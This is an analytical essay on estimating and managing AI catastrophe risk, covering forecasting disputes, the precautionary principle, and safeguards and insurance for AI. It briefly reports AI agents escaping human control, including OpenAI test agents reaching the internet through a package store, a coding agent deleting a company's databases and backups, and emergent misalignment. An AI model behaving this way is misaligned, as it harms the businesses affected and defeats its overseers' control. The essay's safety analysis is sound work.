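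Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call subjective estimates of AI existential risk "feelings dressed up as numbers". They object to using these estimates to set policy, not to forecasting itself. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people an explanation, and that citing a median forecast of 3% doesn't provide one. They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to become AI safety researchers or take up forecasting.

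Narayanan and Kapoor support their third point with a thought experiment. One forecaster always states the true probability. Another does the same but never goes below 1%, and so exaggerates every risk smaller than that. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster will have the better logarithmic score, and a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that nobody can detect such exaggeration.

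This is too pessimistic, because the two forecasters in the example predict different events, and luck in how those events turn out hides the difference in their skill. If both predicted the same events, about 100,000 events would be enough to detect the difference with the logarithmic score, or about 1,000 if every event had a true chance below 1%. A bank regulator or an engineer might be able to collect 1,000 such events. But nobody can collect 1,000 independent events that resemble human extinction, so the objection still holds for P(doom).

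Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about the burden of proof is more open to dispute. They set aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk because, they argue, people who want restrictions must justify their numbers. But someone could equally ask AI companies to justify exposing everybody else to a risk of unknown size. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader of their essay pointed out that uncertainty weakens the arguments on both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can know that a restriction would raise it.

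### The case for stating them anyway

Molly Hickman, who worked at the Forecasting Research Institute and then at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that everyone already makes such forecasts. When Narayanan and Kapoor ask for policies that help even if the risk is "negligible", readers can't tell whether they mean one in a thousand or one in a billion. A number would make this clear, and it would let people see how the forecast changes as evidence arrives and who keeps being surprised by AI progress.

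In Hickman's example, one person puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. Both agree that an AI-enabled cyberattack that shut down the American power grid for a day would increase their worry. The first gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise his estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The second gives it an 80% chance and would move only to 10.2%.

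The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack and a one in a thousand chance that it leads to catastrophe make one in 100,000, which is already ten times his stated total. The mistake supports Hickman's case well, because nobody could have found it if he had said "very unlikely" and "I would be more concerned".

Her evidence from practice is less convincing. Metaculus forecasters raised the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, while some newspapers were still saying it wouldn't happen. The invasion began on 24 February. That forecast was useful, but it concerned an event a few weeks away, with troops visibly gathering at a border. Expressing estimates as numbers makes disagreements about AI clearer, but it doesn't make the estimates more accurate.

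An estimate can also mislead if it doesn't state what it assumes people will do. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1% with strict precautions and 20% without them, and a forecaster is 90% sure that governments will take the precautions. Her overall estimate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. A minister who reads 2.9% as a reason to skip the precautions would raise the risk to 20%. For policy, the two conditional estimates are much more useful than the overall one, but the most quoted surveys rarely give them.

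### Preparing for failures that nobody has predicted

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his colleagues see advanced AI as a source of tail events and black swans. They think some of its worst failures will be ones nobody has thought of, so safety work that waits for a reliable forecast of each failure will miss them. They prefer to borrow design principles from safety engineering in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers try to keep systems controllable even when something unforeseen goes wrong.

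In 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It included no probability estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor strongly disagree with the statement, but they praise its bluntness and prefer it to what they call a charade of quantification. Both sides are willing to discuss the risk without a probability, but they reach nearly opposite conclusions about how urgent it is.

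General safeguards cost money and slow down development, and without numbers it is harder to decide how much of either to accept. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance means 800,000. Either figure would justify cheap precautions, but only the higher one comes close to justifying a halt to AI development, so people who favour a halt have to argue about the probability.

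### Would human-level AI be a black swan?

Some writers argue that the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, would be a black swan. It would have an enormous impact, and experts have often been wrong about when a breakthrough would come. In 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine" a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Wilbur Wright predicted in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but he flew in 1903.

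Wright was badly wrong about when the aeroplane would come, but it can hardly have surprised him, since he was building it. Similarly, companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to create AGI, and forecasters have argued for years about when it will arrive. For anyone who follows this debate, AGI is at most a grey swan. The people who make the black swan argument tend to concede this when they describe AGI as a known unknown.

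The arrival of human-level AI may not be a distinct event, since AI could pass one test of intelligence after another without surprising anyone on any particular day. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a Metaculus question on whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040, to which more than 1,300 forecasters gave a combined probability of 96%. The question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought the definition too weak to matter.

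Although the risk of an AI catastrophe is widely discussed, the catastrophe could still be a black swan if it took a form that no published scenario describes. People had long worried that training could go wrong, for example, but nobody expected that training a model on insecure code would make it praise Nazis. Discussion also doesn't guarantee that the people in charge are paying attention. The Los Angeles Times article *As vote nears, Trump’s AI gamble fuels economic uncertainty* (2026) reports that the alarm of September 2026 caught the White House off guard, although researchers had been publishing estimates of the risk for years.

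Taleb also counts the failure of a widely expected event as a black swan, so AI falling short of expectations could be one. The Los Angeles Times cites analyses in which data-centre spending accounted for nearly all American economic growth in the winter and spring of 2026. The economist Kenneth Rogoff considers a 30% fall in the stock market entirely plausible. But a crash would also be a grey swan, because prominent investors are warning of a bubble.

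### Evidence that could change minds

The next group of tournament questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. A "yes" would favour the experts by a factor of nine, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09 (0.99/0.91), which is very weak evidence that their forecast was better.

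The 2030 results could matter more for judging the value of forecasting. If the most accurate forecasters over the eight years shared a view of the long-run risk, Hickman would have a much better argument for listening to them. If accuracy and risk estimates remained unrelated, Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about track records would be stronger, because even eight years of results would not have helped anyone choose between 3% and 0.38%.

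Records of smaller incidents could help make up for the shortage of past cases. In 2024, there were few incidents in which AI agents had escaped human control. Such incidents are now accumulating, a little like small asteroid impacts. If the damage they do followed a steady curve for years, researchers could estimate the chance of somewhat larger incidents. They still couldn't extend the curve to extinction without evidence that the same process produces both small incidents and extinction, and no theory of AI establishes that link as physics does for asteroids.

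The case made by Hendrycks and his colleagues depends on how often failures come as a complete surprise. Before releasing a model, a developer could publish a list of the serious failures it considers possible, and later count the incidents that were not on the list. If nearly all the incidents were listed, estimating and preventing known failures would be worthwhile, but if a third were missing, general safeguards would deserve more of the funding. In 2024, many such lists would have included an agent leaving its test environment, but almost none would have included emergent misalignment. The entries would have to be specific, because a developer that had listed "unexpected behaviour" could claim to have foreseen everything.

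## Acting when the tail cannot be estimated

Governments and companies have to decide how much AI risk to accept before anyone can say whether 3% or 0.38% is the better estimate. Mountain villages and banks face a similar problem, and they rely partly on measures that work without an exact probability. These measures matter most when the possible loss is ruin, meaning a loss that later gains can't make up for.

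### Why ruin changes the calculation

A small risk of ruin adds up when someone takes it repeatedly. If the chance is p each year and the years are independent, the chance of ruin within n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Chance of ruin per year | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.99% |

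An average over many parties can hide this. Suppose 1,000 firms start with $1 million each and follow a strategy that each year has a 99% chance of earning 5% and a 1% chance of bankrupting the firm. After a century, the average firm has about $48 million, counting the bankrupt ones as zero. A safe strategy that earns 3% a year would leave every firm with $19 million. The risky strategy has the higher average, but about 634 of the firms have nothing and the other 366 have $131 million each. An investor who owns a small share of every firm might reasonably prefer the risky strategy. Humanity is in the position of a family whose whole fortune is in one firm, and such a family would probably prefer the safe one.

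Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as inevitable. That goes too far, because they assume that the risk recurs and never shrinks. If the risk is 1% in the first year and halves every year, the total never exceeds 2%. A risk that people take only once doesn't accumulate.

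Taleb and his co-authors answer that anyone who finds one such risk reasonable will find the next one reasonable too. They have a point about how people behave. A society could respond by limiting the total risk for a century instead of judging each risk separately, but it would then need to estimate the probabilities.

### The precautionary principle

Taleb and colleagues defend a version of the precautionary principle that applies to any action suspected of threatening severe harm to public health or the environment. Under this version, nobody should take such an action without near-certainty that it is safe, and its proponents must prove that it is harmless.

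Nassim Taleb and his co-authors restrict the precautionary principle to harm that is irreversible and spreads through the whole system. Crossing the road doesn't qualify, because one pedestrian's mistake doesn't kill everyone else. Small amounts of nuclear power don't qualify either, because although a reactor accident can do great damage, engineers have studied the limits of that damage, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough. Genetically modified crops do qualify, in their view, because they can crossbreed with wild plants and nobody could then recall them.

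Within this restricted area, Taleb and his co-authors reject cost-benefit analysis because they regard ruin as an infinite loss. But then a one-in-ten chance of ruin and a one-in-a-trillion chance have the same infinite expected loss, and the calculation can't show which is worse. A government would do better to compare the probabilities of ruin directly, which again means estimating them.

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2015) is sceptical of arguments that rest on the burden of proof, and he doubts that the benefits of genetically modified crops must be small compared with the possible harm. But he agrees that risks that affect everyone at once should be treated differently from risks like car crashes, which affect people separately.

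The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong form of the principle gives no guidance. Regulation and inaction both create risks, so the principle forbids them and everything in between. Taleb and his co-authors reply that Sunstein fails to distinguish local harm from global ruin. This distinction answers many of his cases, since a rule that makes food or electricity more expensive doesn't usually threaten humanity.

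The precautionary principle doesn't help when both choices carry a risk of ruin. Suppose a natural catastrophe has a 10 in 100,000 chance of ending civilisation each year. A new technology would halve that risk but add a separate risk of 1 in 100,000. Using the technology would reduce the total to 6 in 100,000, while banning it would leave the total at 10. Taleb and his co-authors distrust such interventions because the side effects may be worse than the original threat, and they prefer to remove the source of the danger. That is good advice when people are causing the danger, but restraint can't remove a natural threat such as an asteroid.

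Opponents also worry that anyone with a worst-case story could block any action, which is why Tetlock wanted explicit probabilities. Taleb and his co-authors propose looking at how harm could spread instead of how plausible each story is. This rules out many stories, such as a monster in Loch Ness, which could do no harm beyond the lake. But a fault in a popular spreadsheet program could spread around the world, so somebody still has to judge whether the result could be ruin. One reader of Gelman's post complained that the paper's case against modified crops relies heavily on possible health effects that have nothing to do with ruin.

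Their most practical suggestion, which avoids these disputes, is to put barriers between the parts of a system so that a failure in one part doesn't spread to the others, whatever caused it.

### On snow

A closed road protects drivers from any avalanche that reaches it, including one of an unexpected size or type. The drawbacks are mostly lost time and trade. If a valley closes its road for ten days each winter and an avalanche reaches it once in five winters, people put up with 50 days of closure for each avalanche they avoid. Some lose patience, as the two people killed at Le Tremble in 1981 may have done when they refused to evacuate. Somebody must also recognise the danger in time, so closures protect against surprises only on days that already look dangerous.

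Skiers can keep to slopes below 30 degrees without any forecast, and slabs seldom slide there even if the snow contains an undetected weak layer. Skiers who follow this rule give up the steep slopes that many of them came for. The rule fails below steeper ground, because a crack that starts on flat snow can reach a slope that does slide, and an avalanche from higher up can cross gentle ground, as at Montroc.

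Planners can widen the hazard zones where they restrict building. Widening a zone by 100 metres along a kilometre of valley floor takes up ten hectares, which is expensive in a mountain village. The extra width protects against avalanches larger than any on record, but only if they follow the expected route, and the avalanche at Montroc did not.

The rule about gentle slopes covers more surprises than the zones do. It depends on friction, which limits every slab, while planners draw the zones from avalanches they know about or can model.

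### In markets

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders, who bear losses first. A bank with $100 billion of assets and $8 billion of capital can lose up to 8% of its assets before it owes more than it owns. Capital absorbs losses whatever their cause, so it is one of the better protections against surprises. Bankers often object to the cost. If shareholders expect to earn six percentage points more than lenders, replacing $4 billion of debt with capital costs $240 million a year. The true cost is probably lower, since shareholders in a safer bank should accept a lower return.

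Bank capital buffers were too small in 2008 partly because regulators let banks hold very little capital against highly rated mortgage bonds, the assets whose risk was most underestimated in the models.

A strict capital minimum can also make a crisis worse. Suppose the bank above must always keep capital equal to 8% of its assets, and it loses $2 billion. It now has $6 billion of capital, which supports only $75 billion of assets, so it has to sell $23 billion of its remaining $98 billion. If other banks do the same, they set off the loop of forced selling that Danielsson describes. Regulators have since added a layer of capital that banks may use up in bad times.

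In a stress test, a regulator describes a crisis and asks each bank to calculate whether it would survive. Banks spend heavily on these calculations, and they may become more alike by all preparing for the same crisis. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed the European test in July 2011 and needed a government rescue that October. The test measured capital, but Dexia ran out of short-term funding. A stress test mainly helps banks prepare for the crisis it describes, though any capital a bank raises after failing the test also protects it in other crises.

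Trading halts give buyers time to appear and exchanges time to catch up with orders. They work the same way whatever caused the fall, but people who urgently need cash can't sell during them. The halt in Chicago in October 1987 may have helped while it lasted, but China's halts in January 2016 went badly. A rule introduced on 4 January automatically stopped trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5% and for the rest of the day after a fall of 7%. It closed the market that same day and again on 7 January, within half an hour of opening, and the authorities then suspended it. Traders who feared being locked in had a reason to sell as prices neared the limit, so the rule may have hastened the fall.

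### For AI systems

**Staged release** means giving a new model to a few users first. Suppose a model answers a billion queries a day, fails seriously once in a million, and its developer needs a day to notice and respond. A full release leads to about 1,000 failures before the developer responds, and a release to 1% of users leads to about ten. Staged release works even for a failure nobody imagined, as long as the failure appears early and no single case is a disaster. It also delays the developer's revenue and the model's benefits to everyone else.

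Restricting access also protects less if competitors catch up. In April 2026, concern about Anthropic's model Claude Mythos led the American Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve to meet leading banks. Other AI firms then tightened the restrictions on their own models, according to Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*. But the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warned in a report that restriction may only delay the threat, as described in Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market*. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos on the same tests of offensive hacking. A delay still helps if defenders use it to repair their software.

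**Limits on what agents can reach** are the closest thing in AI to Taleb's barriers. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS deleted the company's production databases and their backups in nine seconds. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) explains that the agent had used an access token with too many permissions, and that the newest surviving copy of the data was three months old. A narrower token, or a backup the agent could not reach, would have limited the damage whether the cause was a misunderstanding, an attack or something no one had thought of.

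Such limits make agents slower and less useful, because a person has to approve whatever they can't do alone. The limits also fail if a permitted connection leads further than its owners realise, as happened in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a package store.

Pauses after incidents can stop an unforeseen kind of failure from recurring, but only after it has happened once and someone has recognised it. A pause delays work and reduces revenue, and a company that pauses alone may fall behind its competitors. In early July 2026, OpenAI interrupted its tests only until it had repaired the package store, and the agents soon got out again. A pause should therefore end only when the whole danger has been addressed, for example when an outside reviewer agrees that agents can't reach the internet. That condition is much harder to meet than repairing the store.

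A **safety case** is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its writers divide the main claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence. For an agent under test, the main claim might be that it can't seriously damage other companies' systems. One argument could be that it lacks the skill, and another that it has no connection to those systems.

A second line of defense adds much protection only if its errors are independent of the first line's, as with the arguments about particle colliders. Writing a safety case takes scarce experts a long time, and a developer's own staff may be too willing to accept it.

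The argument from lack of skill depends on testers having tried the right tasks. The argument from lack of connection deals with surprises better if it is true, because it covers any behaviour. In July 2026 the argument from lack of connection would have been false, though writing it out might have made someone ask what the package store connected to.

### How insurers price an event without a record

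An insurer usually sets a price by averaging past claims, then adding its expenses and a return for the investors whose money covers bad years. Without past claims, it can use scenarios instead. The table shows a hypothetical insurer's estimates for all the AI policies it has sold.

| Scenario | Chance per year | Claims if it happens | Average yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A widely used model is unavailable for a week | 2% | $50 million | $1 million |
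| Faulty agents delete data at many firms | 0.5% | $400 million | $2 million |
| An AI-assisted attack shuts down a power grid | 0.1% | $3 billion | $3 million |

The average cost is $6 million a year, but half of it comes from the attack, the least certain row in the table. If the true chance of the attack is 1%, the total rises to $33 million. The insurer also needs access to $3 billion to cover the attack. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the insurer pays them an extra $150 million a year, 25 times the average claims. Insurers reduce this cost by using the same money to back other risks, such as hurricanes, that are unlikely to strike at the same time. A scenario missing from the table adds nothing to the price, even if it is likely.

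*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), a paper on estimating losses from advanced AI, proposes a routine for finding missing scenarios. It divides catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those no one has imagined. One team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, and a separate group of underwriters estimates its yearly probability and the losses. An agency combines these estimates with data on real events, publishes the result and orders the next story. Each round moves some events from the unimagined group to the imagined one.

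In the simplest version of their mathematics, the average yearly loss is λ × E(Z), where λ is the number of catastrophes per year and E(Z) is the average loss from each. An analyst who uses only the record would put λ at zero for a type of event that has never happened, so even rough guesses could improve the estimate. But the fuller model assumes the average loss is finite, which excludes tails with an exponent of 1 or below. Nobody can check whether the underwriters' probabilities for unprecedented events are accurate.

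### A terrorism exercise for AI

In August 2026, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard who also led the 2025 paper, proposed with two co-authors that the American government adapt an exercise it already runs for terrorism. Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program after the attacks of September 11. Insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses, and the government pays most of the losses above a threshold. Since 2016, the program has also included a yearly "data call":

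1. The Treasury writes a detailed scenario. In 2026, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and, at about the same time, attack a large cloud provider with malware.
2. Insurers estimate what they would have to pay for damaged property, lost business and injured workers. All but the smallest have had to take part since 2017.
3. They divide the total into the part they would bear themselves and the part the government would bear.
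4. An outside firm combines the answers and removes the insurers' names before the Treasury sees them.

Estimated losses from one scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, exceeded $240 billion. The program costs $4 million to $7 million a year, so Carpenter and colleagues consider an AI version cheap even if its estimates are rough. They add that writing the stories would itself lead people to think of countermeasures.

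The cost argument is strong, but the data call mainly covers what an event would cost, not how likely it is. An AI version would fill in the cost column of the insurer's table and leave the probability column blank. Carpenter and his co-authors expect the discipline of underwriting to calm exaggerated fears. That seems unlikely unless underwriters also estimate probabilities, as the 2025 paper proposed, because they can carefully calculate a very large cost for an absurd scenario.

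They also point out that terrorism looked uninsurable in 2001 and now has a thriving insurance market. The government promised to share losses in 2002, fourteen years before the first data call, so that promise probably did more to build the market than the data calls did. They concede that an AI catastrophe might be global and set off others, in which case the exercise would have to expand so much that it would hardly resemble the original.

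### Why insurers exclude AI

Many ordinary business insurance policies neither mention AI nor exclude it. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports an estimate that such "silent" cover makes up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI. The estimate comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, and some people in the industry call its warnings overblown.

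Insurers have begun to remove this silent cover. *The New AI Coverage Fight*, an article in National Law Review, describes optional standard forms, available since January 2026, that let insurers exclude injury, property damage and advertising claims arising from generative AI. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, the insurance broker Marsh, which represents buyers, told insurers that exclusions would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere.

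An insurer has good reason to fear claims that all arrive together. Suppose it sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, it will pay between $80 million and $120 million in about 95% of years. If every customer uses the same AI model and the claims come only when that model fails, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average is $100 million a year in both cases, but in the second case a single year's claims could bankrupt the insurer.

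Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found that insurers publicly offer cover for some failures, including invented answers, deepfake fraud and the gradual loss of a model's accuracy. They identify dependence on a few underlying models as the only new obstacle to insurance. Their data come from insurers' public statements, and they warn that the actual contracts may cover less.

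The available cover is also small. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, insures against errors by AI models for up to $50 million per policy. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company estimates that an AI catastrophe could do about $100 billion of direct damage, 2,000 times that limit.

Surprising failures can fall outside even a policy that covers AI. Cyber insurance is usually written for attacks by an intruder, but Infosecurity Magazine points out that no intruder was involved at PocketOS, where the company's own AI agent deleted the data with valid credentials. A policy that covered every loss involving AI would pay for unforeseen failures too. The insurer could cap each claim, but 10,000 policies with a $50 million cap could still cost it $500 billion if they all paid out in full at once. Some insurers therefore exclude events in which one AI failure harms many customers.

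GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that AI developers could insure one another through a jointly owned fund, or that governments could cover the largest losses. It also mentions catastrophe bonds, whose investors put up money in advance and earn interest but lose the money if a specified event occurs. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes that each developer pay a higher rate if an independent index gives its safety practices a low score.

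A bond's payment trigger determines whether it covers surprises. A bond that pays after "an AI-assisted attack on a power grid" covers only that, while one that pays when total losses from AI exceed $10 billion covers any cause. Investors would probably charge more for the second because they can't list what might trigger it. The index would still reward only the precautions that its designers had thought of.

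A government can cover larger losses than any bond, but developers have less reason to prevent the worst losses if taxpayers will bear them. The terrorism program reduces this problem by making insurers pay first and recovering some of the government's money through later surcharges. No payout could compensate anyone for human extinction, so insurance helps against that risk only if its conditions make developers more careful.
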